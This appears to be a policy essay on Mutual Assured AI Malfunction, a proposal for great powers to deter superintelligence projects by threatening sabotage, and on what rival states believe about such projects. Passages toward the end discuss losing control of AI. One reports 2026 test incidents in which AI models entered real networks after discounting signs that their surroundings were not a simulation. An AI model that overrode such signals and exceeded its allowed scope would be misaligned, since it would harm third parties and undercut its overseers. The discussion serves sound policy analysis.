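# Deterring Superintelligence Projects by Threat of Sabotage When the Rival Doubts They Would Bring Decisive Advantage

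## The proposal to deter superintelligence by sabotage, and the belief it depends on

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between great powers. Under it, states would refrain from bidding for dominance through artificial intelligence because they would expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They chose the name to echo mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself.

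Here, the developing state is the one whose territory holds the leading AI project, and the rival is the one that would have to threaten sabotage and carry it out if the threat failed. Most writers treat the United States as the developing state and China as the rival. The roles could be swapped, as Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), and Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot compete in AI by other means. Whichever states fill these roles, the threat depends on the rival believing that the project endangers it.

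### Superintelligence and the speed of its arrival

Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser and shifting term for AI that can do the intellectual work of a typical person. A superintelligence would outdo the best experts in areas such as weapons research, AI research and running a business.

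The military worry is that one state could gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist that state. The size of the lead matters more than which state reaches superintelligence first. Delaney notes that getting there a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy, and that China would probably keep its standing if its own systems stayed nearly as good throughout.

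The size of the leader's advantage therefore depends heavily on the speed of what AI researchers call takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. A gradual takeoff lasts years and rivals stay close behind, while a fast one lasts months or less and the gap widens. As a hypothetical example, if the leading state's AI doubles in ability every year, a rival six months behind has about 70 percent of the leader's ability, and keeps that share as long as both hold the pace. If the doubling time drops to one month for both, the same six-month delay leaves the rival with one sixty-fourth of the leader's ability.

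Such a drop might come from an intelligence recursion, in which many AIs design the next generation of AI without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people. In an example Hendrycks gave Frazier and colleagues, a company with about 200 researchers gets an AI that does research well and runs 100,000 copies of it, each at 100 times human speed. That equals the labour of ten million people, or 50,000 times the original staff. Progress would not be 50,000 times faster, because experiments also need chips and time, but a rival might still be unwilling to let the recursion run.

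Deterrence by sabotage best suits a takeoff that lasts months to years, which gives the rival both a reason to act and time to do it. Delaney observes that if takeoff is too fast, the rival may notice nothing until it is too late, and if it is too slow, the developing state may never get far enough ahead to be dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

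### Two ways to deter, two ways to strike first

Deterrence is the practice of discouraging someone from an unwanted act. *Understanding Deterrence* (Mazarr, 2021) describes the standard distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. A state that stations enough troops on its border to defeat an invasion deters by denial, because the attack would probably fail. A state that promises to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons or severe economic sanctions deters by punishment, because even if the invasion succeeded, the harm to the invader would outweigh the gain. Most classic studies rate denial as more reliable. An aggressor can see the troops in its way, but it can persuade itself that the defender will not carry out a threatened punishment.

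MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, since sabotage makes the project fail. It is an odd sort of denial, though, because the rival achieves it by attacking.

A preemptive attack forestalls an imminent one, as when an air force bombs enemy aircraft that are fuelling for a raid. A preventive attack stops a future threat from developing, as when a state bombs a neighbour's reactor years before the neighbour could build a weapon. Writers on MAIM use both words. An early summary, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, predicts that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". Hendrycks and Khoja speak of preemption, but compare it with US efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, which are preventive by the usual definition. The choice of word depends on how near the danger seems, so the same strike on a data centre is preemptive for a government that expects superintelligence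 within weeks and preventive for one that expects it in ten years.

### The argument step by step

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter from Hendrycks's own centre, argues that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose control, and that its rivals are in danger either way.

If the state keeps control of its superintelligence, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. Hendrycks's examples include AI that makes the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines, and a missile defence that could stop most of the missiles a victim fired back. Both would erode a rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja put less weight on any particular weapon than on the steady ability to produce breakthroughs sooner than everyone else. They also say that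 an American promise to use the system peacefully would not reassure Russia.

The state might instead lose control. During a recursion, AIs would design their successors with little human oversight, and nobody could be sure of controlling the result. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone, including the rival and the developing state's own allies, who on this account would also have good reason to object.

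Rivals can see a big AI project coming. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that satellites would spot an enormous data centre in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) disputes how much of a project's actual progress rivals could see. Rivals can also damage a project. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state developing the AI could not fix all these weaknesses quickly without falling behind in the race.

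Together, these points imply that a developing state should expect a bid for dominance to end with a wrecked project, so it holds back. Hendrycks expects competition to move into robotics, chips and drones. He also allows that superintelligence could be developed later on terms other states could accept, for instance with a clear sharing of the benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the deterrent could help even if it failed to stop a state from racing. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would take resources from research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to draw an attack. Ignoring warnings would also reveal its intentions. All of these effects depend on a rival that has decided to give the warnings.

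### The escalation ladder and the measures meant to keep it steady

The proposal describes a ladder of increasingly serious acts. The lowest is espionage, which great powers already conduct. Next comes covert sabotage that degrades the training of AI systems, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. At the top, the rival threatens broader hostilities beyond AI, which reintroduces punishment into a strategy based mostly on denial. Delaney extends the list to nuclear strikes and considers each step much less likely than the one below it. Hendrycks regards physical strikes as largely unnecessary.

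Starting on the lower rungs also lets a rival show that it is alarmed and willing to go further, which gives the developing state time to reconsider. For the same reason, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss the ladder in advance and to talk regularly about red lines, the acts or thresholds that a state says, or lets others infer, would trigger its response. Their main candidate for a red line is an intelligence recursion. They do not think a red line has to be exact, but critics disagree.

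Several other measures should keep a crisis from spreading. States would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack on a power plant does not black out a million homes. Hendrycks compares this to the nuclear doctrine of city avoidance, under which planners aimed missiles at military bases rather than populations. States would also refrain from hardening their AI projects against attack, because a rival could take heavy fortification as preparation for a breakout. Finally, they would open their projects to one another, using technology that confirms where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. The Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly over and photograph each other's territory, is a partial precedent.

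It is strange to ask a government to leave its most valuable industry exposed on purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the alternative is an opaque, fortified race with more panic. They also think deterrence has to come before cooperation, because states will not hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, and the prospect of sabotage supplies one. A minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty, but it does need a state worried enough to threaten sabotage.

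### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

Under MAD, a state holds its weapons back and promises to use them if attacked. The promise is believable because enough weapons would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker. Under MAIM, a state acts before any attack, disabling a rival's project that might one day leave it helpless. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic of the Cold War. MAIM's policy is to act first, while MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by doing so.

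Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and think it helps them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, had listed seven conditions behind nuclear deterrence:

- a clear red line
- visible incoming attacks
- certainty about who launched them
- forces that survive a first strike
- retaliation that is very likely to succeed
- weapons that do not escape their owners' control
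- a shared understanding of the whole arrangement

They judged that MAIM plainly lacks the first three and the last, and that the others are in doubt. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this holds MAIM to the standard of a retaliatory strategy, although it does not require anyone to retaliate. They add that the prospect of sabotage can deter even when the victim cannot prove who did it.

That reply works for retaliation and attribution, but it does little for the last item on the list. The trigger for MAD is an event, and even hostile governments will agree on what a few hundred incoming warheads would do. MAIM relies instead on a forecast, so a data centre that alarms one government may look to another like an expensive facility for running chatbots.

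MAIM also doesn't have to last as long as MAD, which has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold off a destabilizing project for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM can be read as a description of how states will behave or as advice about how they should. Wildeford and Delaney complain that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang blur the two. One defender of the proposal, replying beneath their essay, concedes that the paper could have been clearer. The defender takes the description to be that states can cripple each other's AI projects and have a motive to do so when the gap is large. The advice, in the defender's reading, is to preserve this mutual vulnerability even as technology makes projects easier to hide or protect.

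The readings can come apart. Somebody might be sure that China would bomb American data centres and think it a catastrophe, or might wish for a balance of mutual vulnerability and doubt that it will ever exist. For the descriptive reading, Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and gives each a probability:

1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent). By this he means that the Communist Party falls, or that China stops being a great power.
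2. If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 gives roughly 25 percent. These are one analyst's judgments, so the exact figure deserves little weight. How the total depends on the first premise is more useful. The second and third numbers are conditional on that premise, so halving its probability to 35 percent also halves the total, to just under 13 percent, even if a frightened China would be just as determined to act.

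There is no such calculation for the normative reading. According to Delaney, whether MAIM is the safest path depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, the odds of making superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how one values a future that the United States shares with China. A rival's disbelief also matters differently on this reading, because if the balance is worth having, an advocate of MAIM has a reason to make an unworried rival worry.

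### Where the belief comes in

Delaney's first premise is about what China will *expect*, so it could be true or false whether or not superintelligence would actually give anyone a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise write that sabotage follows when a rival perceives a project as an imminent threat.

Deterrence usually depends on how the state being deterred sees things, and Mazarr writes that the value of a deterrent step lies entirely in its effect on that perception. MAIM also depends on what the state making the threat believes. A country facing invasion needs no theory to know that it has something to defend, but a rival watching a foreign AI project must first believe that the project would bring decisive advantage. Wildeford and Delaney stress that the rival would have to be very confident of this, because acting on it could start a war.

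Saying that "China" or "the United States" believes something is a simplification. Delaney finds it tolerable for China but less so for the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions. The beliefs that matter for sabotage are those of the few people who could order it.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute an all-out race to the same belief, that whoever reaches AGI first will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If both powers believe this, one has a reason to race and the other has a reason to stop it, which is the situation MAIM describes. But one power may believe it while the other does not.

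Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing "where the world might be at later", and that he did not think China was paying attention to the idea. He expected decision makers to come to believe that very powerful AI may arrive within the decade, a view Schmidt calls the San Francisco school, and he expected deterrence to follow then. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect norms to adapt, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. In the original proposal, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that states need only "collectively recognize their strategic situation".

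The proposal depends on rivals seeing a superintelligence project as a threat to their survival, and they may not. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the United States collected physical evidence of the explosion on paper filters. Yet according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, some senior American officials did not believe, or did not want to believe, that their country's atomic monopoly was over until they saw further intelligence. Superintelligence is unlikely to leave evidence that clear. A rival might expect AI to advance gradually, or trust its nuclear weapons to protect it whatever happens. It might also plan to be a fast follower, letting another state go first and then copying, buying or stealing the result. A rival that sees no threat to its survival may not try to deter the developing state.

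## What a rival may doubt, and what it may fear anyway

A government might have at least five reasons to think that a foreign superintelligence project does not threaten its survival. It might expect progress to be gradual, or believe that it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons or quickly catch up. It might also believe that current methods will not produce superintelligence, or that the developing state will be unable to control its superintelligence or put it to military use. These doubts need to be considered separately because different evidence would overturn each one, and some might persist even after superintelligence arrives.

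Some of these beliefs conflict. A government that is sure current methods will fail has little reason to steal the results. If a government expects the developing state to lose control of its system, it has reason to be more frightened than before.

### Slow progress and wrong methods

In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that superintelligence means world domination, first because progress had been gradual. The United States had kept its lead since 2022, but capabilities had advanced at what they called a digestible pace, and China was only about six months behind. The defender of MAIM who replied beneath their essay accepted the logic, writing that neither power would have as much incentive to attack if both were highly confident that the gap would stay small throughout.

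So the two sides agree about what follows from gradual progress but disagree about whether progress will stay gradual. A rival that expects it to is extending a trend, and an intelligence recursion is the event most likely to break that trend, so the rival should at least keep watching for one. It may not see one in time, and the Modern War Institute disputes the common assumption that great powers will know how far and how fast their competitors' AI has advanced.

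AI could also improve quickly while military power changes slowly. Two essays make this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania and RAND, a US research organisation. Karl Mueller of RAND assumes that AGI would need more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, explains why. Even if an AI had a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories, settle the production process and teach an army to use the drones. This takes thousands of decisions by people with different goals and knowledge. Fearon suspects that the country with the best-organised defence industry will gain the greatest military advantage, and that how well the industry is organised depends more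 on a country's government and society than on its AI.

A rival may instead think that current methods will fail. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will scale up to superintelligence. China might therefore focus on new designs that need fewer chips, and could be unprepared if language models did reach superintelligence.

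This doubt also changes how a government interprets what its spies and satellites find. If a rival builds a data centre ten times larger than its last one, someone who expects gradual progress will see a sign that the gap may be growing, but someone who thinks the method is a dead end will see more wasted money. Intelligence about inputs such as data centres will not change the sceptic's mind, and intelligence about results may come late.

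### Fearon's nuclear argument

Nikita Lalwani, a former technology director at the White House National Security Council, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think AI's effect on nuclear deterrence matters more than its boost to economies or conventional forces. They said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that AI can give a state only limited dominance as long as other states can still retaliate.

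Fearon argues that they will be able to. He uses "AGI" for everything from present-day models to superintelligence, and his argument does not depend much on when each arrives. If he is right, a rival could expect a fast takeoff and still feel safe from conquest.

Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat an enemy's forces before it could inflict the worst harm on the population, so the larger army and economy usually decided who could invade whom. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States, with a far larger arsenal, has not even been able to make the Kim government stop its weapons programme. Fearon infers that enormous economic growth from AI would not give a state much power to invade a nuclear-armed opponent either.

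A state could overturn this only by destroying its opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike or building a near-perfect defence against retaliation. Fearon goes through how AI might help with either.

An AI might hack the systems that carry launch orders. The defender can disconnect these systems from outside networks ("air-gapping") much more rigorously than today. Some messages still have to travel by radio, but the defender can protect them with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. A codebreaker can't recover the message, however intelligent it is, if the codes are truly random, at least as long as the message, and never reused. A successful cyberattack would probably have only temporary effects, so the attacker would have to follow it by attacking physically or overthrowing the government.

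An AI might instead predict what the defender will do. Fearon answers that the defender can randomize. If a general chooses between several options by flipping a coin in a private room, no AI can predict the result before the order goes out, because it lacks the detailed physical information needed to do so. The defender can decide where to send a mobile launcher in the same way.

A physical first strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same time. Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from all the necessary sensors may be too hard for any computer, and that the defender can use decoys to make the problem as hard as it likes. Thousands of steps must go right, and the attacker cannot rehearse the operation against the real target.

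The lack of testing matters because a small change in the chance of destroying each weapon greatly changes the chance of destroying them all. Suppose an attacker must destroy 200 weapons and has an independent 99 percent chance against each. Its chance of destroying them all is about 13 percent. If the chance against each is 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 82 percent. That difference of less than one percentage point per weapon could decide whether an attack looks hopeless or tempting, and the attacker cannot find out by experiment which figure is right. Even at the higher figure, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one weapon survives.

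Fearon thinks perfect missile defence would be even harder. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys multiply the number of objects to track. A state could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, by smuggling small devices into the enemy's country in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs, or by hiding them on the seabed. American missile defence seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. A colleague of Fearon's suggests that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the great powers could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

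Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that can brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in that world. He objects more broadly that if people may assign superintelligence any power consistent with physics, they can assume away every defence, which leaves nothing to discuss.

Fearon's argument is much stronger for a state's survival than for its other interests. He compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. Between nuclear powers it becomes an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. This favors a government defending its own capital but is less help in defending contested territory, and he accepts that the first state to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize some.

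Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this lesser advantage "subnuclear dominance" and distinguish it from a "strategic monopoly", which cancels nuclear deterrence altogether. Their examples of subnuclear weapons include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Fearon gives strong reasons to doubt that a state could gain a strategic monopoly. A rival that accepted all of them could still expect to lose influence, territory or allies to a state with subnuclear dominance, and would have to decide whether to risk a war to prevent that.

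A ruling party may also fear losing power without an invasion. Mueller notes that advocates of AGI have suggested it could manipulate other countries' political systems. Missiles are of little use against that, and the party may fear it more than a foreign army. Fearon considers it fanciful that an AI could persuade huge majorities to adopt any opinion its owner wanted. He expects propaganda to spread distrust and division instead, which would still worry a government that values control over public opinion.

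### Whether the defender can keep up

Nearly all of Fearon's answers are countermeasures, which a state must have ready before it needs them. The best reply to him is that the defender might not have time to prepare them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". On this view, Fearon is mistaken to examine possible weapons one at a time, because the defender would face a stream of them and might still be countering one when the next arrived.

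*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, applies this to nuclear forces. It accepts that nuclear weapons would hold off a superintelligent opponent for a time, which their owner could use to make its forces more resilient. But it argues that a state without a comparable AI base would do this too slowly and would eventually lose its power anyway. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also argues that a large enough lead in AI could undo the protection nuclear weapons provide. Military planners have long considered counterforce attacks, which target the enemy's nuclear forces, and a successful one could end the war in hours.

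How much this weakens Fearon's case depends on the countermeasure. Coin flips require no research, air gaps require very little, and decoys are cheap. Submarines and long-range torpedoes take years to build, so a faster innovator might pull ahead there. But the attacker has to build things too. An AI might need only a week to design a sensor network covering the Pacific, but somebody would have to manufacture it and lay it in the sea, probably with the rival watching. The defender also has the easier job, because only a few of its warheads need to survive, while the attacker has to find practically all of them.

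Fearon's argument therefore looks strong for the first years after superintelligence, but weaker the longer one state keeps a large lead. It also assumes that the threatened state reacts. A rival that stopped improving its forces because it fully trusted the ones it had would give up the protection Fearon describes.

That trust could fail even if the weapons stayed safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists ways AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, such as autonomous weapons that attack command systems very quickly, or intelligence work that finds warheads and submarines. It adds that the mere impression that an adversary can do these things might be enough to weaken deterrence. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. A state that came to doubt its deterrent might simply build more weapons, which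 he warns would bring its own dangers.

### Letting the leader go first

A rival may also expect to benefit from the leader's success. Mueller points out that China might be content to let the Americans win the race to AGI, in the belief that it would be better at putting the technology to work. China would then prioritize espionage, and sabotage would be counterproductive because it would damage what China hoped to copy.

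The most direct method is to steal a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney thought that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. A slower method is distillation, in which developers put many questions to a strong "teacher" model and train a "student" model on the answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a case Reuters found in which researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model. With translations, these became 10,750 examples for training a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

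In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024, often through middlemen to get round American companies' restrictions on users in China. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

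A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Chinese officials defend it as a standard technique, and AsiaOne notes that it is not illegal. Distillation has military as well as commercial benefits. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a review of more than 80 papers and patents found Chinese military researchers training their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

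Whatever the cause, the followers are only months behind the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap for open-weight models, which many Chinese companies release, by finding the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Several earlier flagships had been roughly two to six months behind when they came out. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports a possible lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, given export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

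A government could reasonably conclude from these figures that following works, but they describe a period in which American companies have sold access to most of their best models soon after building them. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Distillation also requires answers from the stronger model, and a state that began an intelligence recursion might keep the resulting models to itself, cutting off the follower when it most needed those answers. Even where access continues, the US agencies advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so a follower cannot be sure that what it copies is sound.

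A follower could still steal the weights of a private model if security stayed poor. That might not be enough, since it would need chips to run them, and Delaney notes that China could have the same models as the United States and still be unable to compete. The researchers in Shanghai had a different worry, that heavy use of distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

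Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list the theft of model weights among the acts of covert sabotage on MAIM's escalation ladder. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, reasons that theft is arguably an attack because it narrows the gap between states. A fast follower might therefore take some of the ladder's lower steps without intending to stop anyone's project.

### How a six-month gap can become five years

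The plan to follow the leader relies on the gap staying small in capability as well as in time. In reply to Wildeford and Delaney, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a few months' lead may mean little today, but a state that automated its AI research could turn it into a very large one. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" once AI systems help to make smarter ones.

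Suppose the leading project is six months ahead and enters a recursion. The follower continues at the ordinary pace and reaches the same starting point six months later. If the recursion makes progress ten times as fast, the leader has meanwhile made 6 × 10 = 60 months of ordinary progress, so the gap is now five years. If the recursion only doubles the pace, the gap is one year. In general, the gap is the follower's delay multiplied by the speed-up:

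| Speed of the leader's progress | Follower starts 3 months behind | Follower starts 6 months behind | Follower starts 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pace | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| Ten times as fast | 2.5 years | 5 years | 7.5 years |

Being one year behind is a serious problem in some markets and perhaps on some battlefields, but a follower five years behind may not understand what it is competing with. ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat a tenfold speed-up as a fairly cautious assumption, under which a decade of AI development takes a year.

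If the follower starts its own recursion at the same tenfold pace, the gap stops growing. The follower is still five years of ordinary progress behind, but it now covers that distance in six months. If it has fewer chips and manages only a fivefold speed-up, it falls behind by another five months of ordinary progress every month. If the leader runs out of easy discoveries, the follower catches up.

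Stealing the leader's model at any stage would immediately close most of the gap, at least until differences in chips opened it again. But the thief would have to act quickly, because at ten times the ordinary pace, a three-month-old copy is missing two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress.

The calculation measures progress in AI, while Fearon's delays apply to anything that must be manufactured. A leader with a six-month head start would have about six months before the follower had very capable AI of its own to help design countermeasures. That is a short time to build a system for finding submarines. It might be plenty for a cyberattack, which requires no manufacturing and could prolong the lead if it hit the follower's AI projects. So the follower's plan is safest if progress stays gradual. In a fast takeoff, the follower would have to fall back on its nuclear weapons.

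### Fear of a system nobody controls

All of this concerns a superintelligence that its owners can control. Delaney notes that one they lost control of would be no better for China than American domination. A rival could therefore have a motive for sabotage even if it were certain that no government would ever use superintelligence to dominate it.

A rival cannot count on nuclear weapons to deter a runaway AI, which, unlike a government, might have no cities or population to lose. Fearon does not claim that they would deter one. When he lists the security problems that others expect from AGI, he says he has no considered view on artificial entities acting for themselves. Fast following does not help either, since a rival that copied a dangerous system would then have one of its own.

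A rival's doubts about the developing state's competence can be reassuring or alarming. Mueller writes that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to "effectively control and wield" AGI built by an American company. This doubt is reassuring if they mean that the government would struggle to get the company's system into military service, but they should be alarmed if they mean that the company might lose control of it.

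A rival can fear a runaway without thinking it likely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recount that before the first atomic test, scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million. They fear that officials in a race to superintelligence might accept a risk of ten percent or more if the alternative was to fall behind. The rival would bear the same risk with no prospect of the project's rewards.

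Some of the danger has already appeared in a mild form. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta each acknowledged that AI models had entered real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In Anthropic's cases, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on with the task. They were not superintelligences, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it first disclosed.

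These incidents are weak evidence that AI will one day escape human control, but good evidence for a more modest fear, that an American company's test could accidentally damage someone else's network. A foreign government might also not recognise the damage as accidental. Wildeford and Delaney warn that attacks by AI could be very hard to attribute, and a government that finds an American model inside its power grid may respond before the company can explain.

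Whether someone who expects gradual takeoff would be less afraid of losing control of AI depends on how that might happen. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe three ways: an intelligence recursion could advance too fast for its safeguards, one person could deliberately release a dangerous system, or people could slowly hand over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back.

The gradualist has good reason to worry less about a runaway recursion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think people would probably lose control of a full-speed recursion, partly because nobody can test its later stages without risking disaster, and there may be only one chance to get it right. Gradual progress would allow many chances. Each generation of AI would be only a little better than the last, so new kinds of failure should show up first in systems that people can still switch off. Defenders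 would also have AI nearly as capable as any that escaped.

That reasoning is much weaker against fears of accidents and deliberate misuse. The 2026 incidents happened without superintelligence, and a gradual takeoff means more years in which companies use powerful systems that they only partly control. Fearon, who dismisses AI-enabled conquest, is most worried about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. If everyone could make a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He thinks the United States and China might cooperate against this danger, as the superpowers once did against the spread of nuclear weapons, though the civilian uses of the same technology would make cooperation much harder.

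A rival that expects AI to advance gradually could still fear that people will slowly hand over their decisions to it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how AI could go from writing emails to running supply chains that no human understands, until switching it off would wreck the economy. But this would happen separately in every country that automated heavily, including the rival's own, so bombing an American data centre would not make China any less dependent on Chinese AI.

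A gradualist is therefore likely to fear frequent, limited harm more than a single catastrophe. Sabotage is a poor remedy for such harm, and shared testing standards or a hotline for AI incidents would work better. Some sabotage could even increase the danger. The lower rungs of MAIM's ladder include secretly tampering with an opponent's training data or model weights, which may make the model harder to control. A rival that worries mainly about control would have reason to avoid those rungs, although they are the least likely to start a war.

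## What governments are known to believe

Governments rarely publish what they think a foreign AI project could do to them, so the evidence comes from officials' speeches and articles, national plans, budgets, company executives and the outside analysts who interpret these sources. Most of it concerns China, and most of the argument about China is over whether its leaders want AGI. MAIM depends instead on whether they fear another country's AGI. A government could want AGI for its factories without fearing a foreign project, or fear one despite having no hope of building AGI itself.

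### What Chinese officials say about American AI

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on the dangers of AI. His ministry oversees the country's intelligence services and secret police, so he would probably have a say in any covert sabotage. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking that endangers China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using the models against China.

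Chen listed six risks, which appear in Chinese in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on a financial news site:

- hostile forces who use fake videos, articles and bot accounts to undermine political security
- automated hacking
- espionage and leaks of data
- countries with a technological lead that use export bans and closed systems to hold others back
- opaque algorithms and misused data that make society harder to govern
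- warfare in which the side with better algorithms gains the initiative

The list includes neither superintelligence nor a foreign state that could disarm China. The first risk comes closest, because political security means above all the Communist Party's hold on power, and Delaney counts the party's fall as disempowerment. But Chen was describing cheap propaganda, which already exists. Sabotaging an American data centre would do little to stop it, because anyone can produce the same material with a free Chinese model.

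Chen does think AI could shift the balance of power. He opens the article by calling AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among the major powers, as translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). In April he had written about military AI as a front in that rivalry in Qiushi, the party's leading theory journal, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). This is a fear of losing battles and influence, which is closer to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call subnuclear dominance than to the end of China as a great power.

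Chen's article is better evidence than most official statements. He wrote it for the journal of China's internet regulator to argue for a stronger system of AI security, which gave him a reason to exaggerate foreign dangers. If he had been worried about an American superintelligence, saying so would have helped his case. But a spy chief planning to sabotage one might well keep quiet about it.

Diplomats' statements are harder to interpret. On September 12 Dario Amodei called in an essay for AI companies to slow down and for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reported. The state-run Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold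 War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The chip restrictions gave Beijing good reason to reject the package whatever it believed about takeoff, even if fear of American superintelligence might otherwise have led it to welcome a slowdown.

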